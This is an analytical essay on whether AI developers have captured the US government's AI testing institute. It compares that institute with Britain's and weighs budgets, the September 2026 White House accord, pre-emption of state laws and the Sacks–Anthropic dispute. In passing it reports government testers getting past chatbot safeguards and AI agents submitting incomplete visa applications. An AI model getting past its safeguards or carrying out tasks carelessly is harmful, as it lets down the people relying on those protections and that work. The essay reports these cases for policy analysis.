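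Developers have also supported an alternative to government testing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have promoted independent firms that evaluate their companies' safety practices, and companies that joined the White House accord of September 2026 promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). A company can limit what such a firm sees or stop using it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role is left for government testing if companies arrange their own.

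Gottheimer answers that private firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a good reason for the government to keep testing AI for biological weapons and cyberattack risks, where the most important comparisons may be secret, but a weaker reason for it to test whether an AI agent books the right flight. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process even for that kind of test.

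### Why the British institute has more

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. Both can be right because they count different US funds. UK AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound.

| American figure | Amount | UK AISI's budget is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation only | $10 million | 8.8 times |
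| Appropriation plus this year's half of the technology loan | $15 million | 5.9 times |

One-eighth implies a British budget of about $80 million, so the Associated Press probably used a slightly different figure or exchange rate. The six-to-one ratio is better for comparing what the two institutes can do this year, and the higher one is better for comparing what their governments have committed to, because the loan will run out. UK AISI has more than three times the staff, so it has up to twice as much money per employee, and some of that money goes to outside researchers.

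The British institute has also kept to its mission better. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, created it in 2023. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept funding it under a new name, and it has since outlasted another change of prime minister. It had an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Developers still publicly credit its findings.

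None of this seems to depend on developers lobbying for the institute. Most of the companies whose models it tests are American and have far less at stake in British elections than in American ones. They give the institute access to their models, which allows it to report findings to ministers, and the ministers who fund it want those findings. The British government usually controls Parliament, so a prime minister who wants a larger institute can have one. In the United States, a president's adviser and a committee chairman can both want a larger institute and still have to wait for congressional appropriators to fund it.

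One weakness of the comparison is that Britain has fewer frontier developers than the United States. British ministers risk little when a report embarrasses an American company, and expert testing gives them influence they could not otherwise have over such companies. American officials have more to lose from an unfavorable report on an American model. UK AISI might have had more trouble if OpenAI and Anthropic were British.

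### Other reasons CAISI survived

CAISI's usefulness to security officials is the best rival explanation for its survival. Much of its work since 2025 has concerned cyber and weapons risks and foreign systems. Trump's June 2026 order directed agencies to develop classified tests that decide which models the voluntary reviews cover, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). An administration that wants to know what Chinese models can do, or whether an American model can break into a power company, needs people who can test them. This explanation also fits the losses, because officials who value CAISI for its advice don't need it to publish and may prefer that it doesn't.

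But the government could give security work to agencies other than CAISI. The National Security Agency has more money and cleared staff than CAISI, and the June order put the Treasury Department in charge of coordinating a clearinghouse for software flaws.

Low cost is a weaker explanation of CAISI's survival. Its budget is too small to attract anyone looking for savings, but the Office of Technology Assessment was cheap too, and Congress closed it. Few people notice when a small program is gone. Low cost might explain why nobody bothered to close CAISI in 2025, but it can't explain why the administration gave it new work.

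Bipartisan sponsors probably helped as well. Obernolte, a Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, had sponsored a bill for the institute in 2024, under President Biden, so the Trump administration could not treat the institute as purely a Biden project. His support is hard to separate from the companies' support, because the 2024 letter asked for a bill like his. A sponsor can cite industry backing when seeking votes, and companies prefer to endorse bills with a sponsor in the majority party.

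The order of events doesn't show whether developers' support helped the institute survive. Developers asked for it to be kept before the 2025 renaming, as we would expect if their support mattered, but security officials had also begun working with it by then. We would need to know what Lutnick and his advisers heard in the spring of 2025, and from whom.

The developers' other requests are a better guide to how much their support counts. They failed to get a law in 2024, and a bill that no large developer seems to oppose has been pending since June 2026. OpenAI's request for more money had produced no increase by early December. If Lutnick kept CAISI mainly because companies asked him to, it is odd that the same companies had so little success with Congress. It may be easier to persuade one friendly cabinet secretary than both chambers of Congress, particularly when he only has to leave something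 in place.

The 2027 appropriation will be a harder test of the companies' support because it requires new money. If Congress doubled CAISI's budget while cutting the rest of NIST, neither low cost nor inertia could explain it. Even then, the companies' support would not be the only explanation, since the attack on Hugging Face also gave members of Congress a reason to want more testing.

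## Whether developers' support is a sign of capture

OpenAI has asked for more money for CAISI, an office that tests the company's models but can't order changes to them. OpenAI may find the tests useful, or it may prefer a weak examiner to a strong one. Either motive would lead to the same request, so the request alone doesn't show that OpenAI has captured the office.

### What a claim of capture has to show

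Daniel Carpenter, who wrote about Pinchot's foresters, later edited a book on capture with David Moss, a Harvard Business School professor. They thought people were diagnosing capture far too readily. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the process by which an industry, through its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The definition covers how officials apply a law as well as how legislators write it. Anyone who claims that capture has happened should do three things:

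- Define the public interest in a way that other people could show to be mistaken.
- Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
- Show that the industry intended the change and acted to bring it about, with enough effect to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive alone doesn't prove capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a son who argued bitterly with his father days before the father was murdered. Detectives would have good reason to investigate the son, but the argument would not justify a conviction. Evidence that an industry benefits from a regulation isn't proof either, because almost every regulation benefits someone. Olney's remark that the ICC could stand between the railroads and the people also doesn't prove capture, since he was predicting how the commission would behave.

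In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Existing stations benefited, because more frequencies would have made room for competitors, and later writers often attributed the decision to the stations' quiet influence. According to Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the episode and found no evidence that the stations had put improper pressure on the commission. Listeners and radio manufacturers supported the decision too, because it kept costs down and protected reception.

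Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting all three requirements. Even there, they say, it is still hard to prove that the airlines caused the board's behavior.

Defining the public interest is already difficult in CAISI's case. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that a law Congress has passed can represent the public interest, in which case capture means policy that serves the industry instead of the law's purpose. CAISI has no such law, so its critics have to take a position on which policies serve the public. The New Rambler's review of the book, *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, stresses this requirement.

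A modest standard would be that someone independent of both the developer and the president should learn of a serious danger in a model soon after the testers do. People could object, for example, that the details of a security flaw help attackers. The standard would then need an exception for those details, but people could still use it to tell when an institute was failing the public.

### Strong, weak and cultural capture

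Capture can be a matter of degree. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs and *C* the loss caused by industry influence. In the simplest version of Moss and Carpenter's test, capture is weak if *B* − *K* − *C* is still above zero, meaning that the public is better off with the regulation than without it. Capture is strong if *C* pushes the total below zero.

Suppose a testing office prevents $50 million of harm a year and costs $10 million. If industry influence makes it miss $25 million of that harm, the capture is weak, because the public still gains $15 million, and it makes sense to repair the office. If influence makes it miss $45 million, the capture is strong, because the public loses $5 million and would do better to replace or close the office. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and that some weak capture affects most agencies.

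Firms can also use capture to make regulation less strict than the law or the public interest would require, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think it is now more common than the older kind, in which firms wanted rules that kept out competitors.

In cultural capture, officials come to share the industry's assumptions and may sincerely think that helping the industry is the best way to serve the public. The standard of proof is the same, so someone still has to show that the firms set out to shape those assumptions for their own benefit and that the public lost by it.

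An agency's need for industry information doesn't prove capture either. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, who wrote a chapter of the book, showed that regulators of complex activities may appear to favor an industry because only the firms have the knowledge the regulators need. Such regulation may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

### What 17 interviews found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how companies try to influence American policy on general-purpose AI. Kevin Wei conducted 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former. Five were with researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British organizations.

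| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and take part in policymaking directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers whom policymakers consult | 10 |
| Information management | Shape what policymakers know | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from policymakers' respect for them | 7 |
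| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They mostly feared that this influence would produce weak rules or none, which fits corrosive capture better than Stigler's theory. The experts gave 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but goals such as innovation and competitiveness could conflict with it.

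The counts show which channels experts noticed, but a channel that 15 people mention may still have little effect. Wei and colleagues recruited experts through referrals and convenience sampling, and did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They also showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have led some to mention channels they would not have thought of on their own. The interviews took place before the American institute signed its first testing agreements, so they can't show whether those agreements led to capture.

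Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed, describing the companies' influence in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* as a growing threat to the rule of law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and policymakers who know they lack expertise ask those companies for it. These conditions are a reason to look for capture, but we still need evidence of what the companies did and what changed as a result.

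### Who controls access and publication

In August 2024 NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute would study how to measure and reduce the models' risks and planned to give the companies feedback. NIST did not say in the announcement who would decide whether to publish the results.

At first the institutes published some unwelcome results. In November 2024 they released a joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which the American testers got past the model's safeguards in most cases. About four months later, Anthropic asked the Trump administration to preserve the American institute. Anthropic would have had little reason to do that if it could tolerate only a harmless examiner.

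The British record is similar, with some limits. In May 2024 UK AISI reported that simple tricks could defeat the safeguards of every chatbot it had tested, but it didn't name the chatbots, so no company could lose customers over the results. Developers' own safety documents include findings about named models, but readers can't tell whether the companies left anything out.

In the United States, developers still control access to their models, and since June 2026 the administration has controlled publication. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News (2026), so outsiders could not check what the companies had agreed to.

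Voluntary access is a weakness, but it does not show that policy has moved toward the industry, because the institute's testing was voluntary from the start. There is a better example of such a move. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government.

The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had criticized the order and endorsed Trump in 2024, so the industry may have had some influence. But Trump had also promised voters he would revoke the order, and Carpenter and Moss think deregulation with voters' approval is less likely to be capture than deregulation that an agency starts itself. To show capture, we would need evidence that investors or developers were behind the promise and that the public was worse off without the reports.

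### People who have worked on both sides

Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead the OpenAI team that worked on making models behave as intended. Collin Burns, who was CAISI's director for four days, came from Anthropic. Few people outside these companies know how to test frontier models, so a ban on hiring from them would leave CAISI with weaker testers.

Cultural capture is the main danger. Suppose a tester helped design a safety method at a developer, and years later chooses the tests for that developer's newest model. The tester might test for dangers that the method handles well, without noticing that other dangers are missing. Nobody would have asked the tester to favor the developer, and the tester would probably deny having done so.

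UK AISI also recruits from developers. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before joining, and Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has still published unwelcome findings, so hiring from developers does not by itself stop an institute from publishing them. The comparison is weaker evidence on cultural capture, because published findings don't show which tests the staff never thought to run.

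An institute could check for this by asking a second team, with no former employees of the developer, to choose tests for the same model independently. If the first team repeatedly left out tests that the second team considered essential, the institute would have a reason to change who chooses them. To protect other agencies, Moss and Carpenter similarly recommend giving some staff the job of arguing against the prevailing view.

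### State laws in exchange for audits

According to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026), the draft Great American AI Act would, for three years, override state laws on how companies develop AI models. In return, the largest developers would have to accept the licensed audits and publish safety information, and whistleblowers would get legal protection.

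Carpenter and Moss use pre-emption as an example of how corrosive capture can work. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency ruled that certain state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. Borrowers lost state protections and had to rely on federal supervisors, including the Office of Thrift Supervision, which failed to make Washington Mutual correct its problems.

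Pre-emption doesn't always weaken oversight. The draft would be stricter on outside audits than California's SB 53. A resident of a state with no law on frontier models would gain some protection, and would lose nothing unless that state later wanted to pass its own law.

But the audits' effect would depend on the standard they used. The U.S. House of Representatives draft counts a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a developer expects $100 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the precautions could pass. If the true chance were 3 percent, the expected loss would be $150 billion and the precautions should fail. Nobody can measure such a chance precisely, and the auditor would get much of the information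 used to estimate it from the developer.

OpenAI's 2025 request for relief from state laws shows that a developer wanted this kind of exchange. We don't know whether the request shaped the draft. To find out, we would have to compare the companies' suggested wording with the draft and ask the sponsors where particular clauses came from.

The draft stalled, so as of early December 2026 developers had asked for the bargain but had not gotten it. That is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. If Congress passes the draft later, the question will be whether the federal rules protect people better than the state laws they replace.

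### An accord on self-policing

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, use an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee this work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

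Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not explain who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also lacks a government-appointed auditor and a common testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards, a job that CAISI could have led. ABC News reported that the administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

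The terms are easy on developers, but that alone does not show policy moved toward them. Before the accord, no federal law required outside audits, and a weak promise to use auditors is probably slightly better than none. The accord would do harm if politicians treated it as a reason not to pass a law. An audit the company controls could then reassure the public while giving it little protection.

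The accord itself allows for the possibility that Congress will turn its measures into law. In October Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said the group was considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, according to MeriTalk (2026). He was responding partly to a case where Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. He described this work as building on the accord, which suggests that the accord has not yet ended discussion of binding rules.

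It is also unclear who wanted a voluntary approach. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for government guardrails, while Trump preferred light regulation. But a company's public requests may differ from what its executives fund. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, is a main backer of Leading the Future, which campaigns against separate state laws.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

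In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", 404 Media reported. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

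Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after the post, Amodei rejected the charge in a statement that included the phrase "speaking honestly about risks and benefits", quoted by Market Briefs. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

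Sacks's charge is about barriers to competitors, the form of capture that Stigler described. A large developer could plausibly gain from such barriers. But Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before, and that law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic has to meet these duties and most startups don't, which is the opposite of what a company seeking a barrier would want.

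Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world (Fortune, 2026). Amodei responded on X. Even if he did make the remark, it would be evidence of ambition, not of anything Anthropic did to a regulator. Sacks's case would be stronger if Anthropic campaigned for a license that it could easily get and newer companies could not.

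An accusation of capture can also serve the accuser's interests. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how companies can warn about capture in order to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues also have doubts about accusations that suit the companies making them. Sacks and other venture capitalists invest in startups that might have to follow state laws, but that doesn't make Sacks's argument false, just as Anthropic's revenue doesn't make Clark's false.

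*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further than Anthropic's defenders, arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It also predicts that groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, will try to influence an AI regulator.

The dispute was about state laws, not the institutes, but it shows that developers and investors don't all want the same policy. This matters because anyone who claims capture has to identify who did the capturing.

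### Did politicians silence CAISI?

The order to stop publishing assessments is the strongest evidence that policy moved away from the public interest, and developers had a reason to welcome it. But the administration gave the order, and there is no public evidence that a developer asked for it.

Moss and Carpenter cite two studies to argue that an agency can be weak without having been captured. Political appointees often have their own reasons for controlling an agency, and Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that appointees affected enforcement at the Mine Safety and Health Administration in ways that industry influence did not explain. Christopher Carrigan found that the Minerals Management Service, which many people blamed for being too close to oil companies before the 2010 Gulf spill, had also faced pressure from voters and legislators who gave it conflicting goals.

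CAISI's recent history fits this pattern. The administration removed Burns partly out of dislike for Anthropic and put export controls on that company's models, which it would not have done if it simply did what developers wanted.

But the two explanations can overlap, because politicians can act for an industry without a written request. During the dispute over Anthropic's models, Ryan Baasch, a deputy director of the National Economic Council, kept pressing demands that Transformer describes as more industry-friendly and closer to Sacks's views. If investors persuaded officials that public assessments would help China or encourage regulation, the order could be both a political decision and the result of industry influence.

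### Which explanation fits best

The case for capture depends more on the pattern than on any one event. Since January 2025, developers have been freed from a reporting duty, gained secrecy for CAISI's findings and promised to police themselves. Companies and investors have also spent heavily on elections. Each change helped at least some developers, and CAISI's continued existence lets politicians say that someone is checking the models. If this is corrosive capture, the companies could want CAISI to survive because it can't do much to them.

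Developers may instead be ordinary clients that value the tests. Anthropic supported the institute after a critical report, and developers have included UK AISI's findings in their safety documents. If they had captured American policy, Congress would probably have given them the bargain on state laws by now.

Political control best explains why CAISI stopped publishing. The administration ordered it to stop, decided who would run it and kept the administration's own testing framework secret. Political control would also explain why UK AISI, which tests some of the same companies' models, has remained more open. But this explanation leaves open whether developers lobbied the administration in private, and whether they will resist publication if a later president allows it.

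| What to look for | If developers captured CAISI | If developers are ordinary clients | If politicians control CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of the June 2026 order | A developer or investor asked for it | Developers had no part in it or objected | Officials proposed it for their own reasons |
| Assessments that stay secret | Mostly critical ones about American developers | No pattern that protects developers | Those that embarrass the president or contradict his policy |
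| Developers' response to a critical public report | They restrict access or ask officials to punish the testers | They fix the flaw and keep giving access | They take their complaint to the White House |
| A new president allows publication | Developers lobby to keep reports secret | Developers accept publication | Publication resumes quickly |

The records would be the most useful evidence, because the other signs can have more than one cause. For example, a developer might restrict access after a critical report because the report was wrong. Democrats will run the committees of both chambers from January 2027, so they could ask who requested the June order and require the Commerce Department to list every unpublished assessment. The list would need only the name of each model, the date of the test and the reason for secrecy, so it would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

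Developers' behavior may provide a test sooner. Clayton's group has until about February 1, 120 days from October 4, to make its recommendations. If it recommends a legal duty to report incidents, the companies that signed the accord will have to decide whether to support it.
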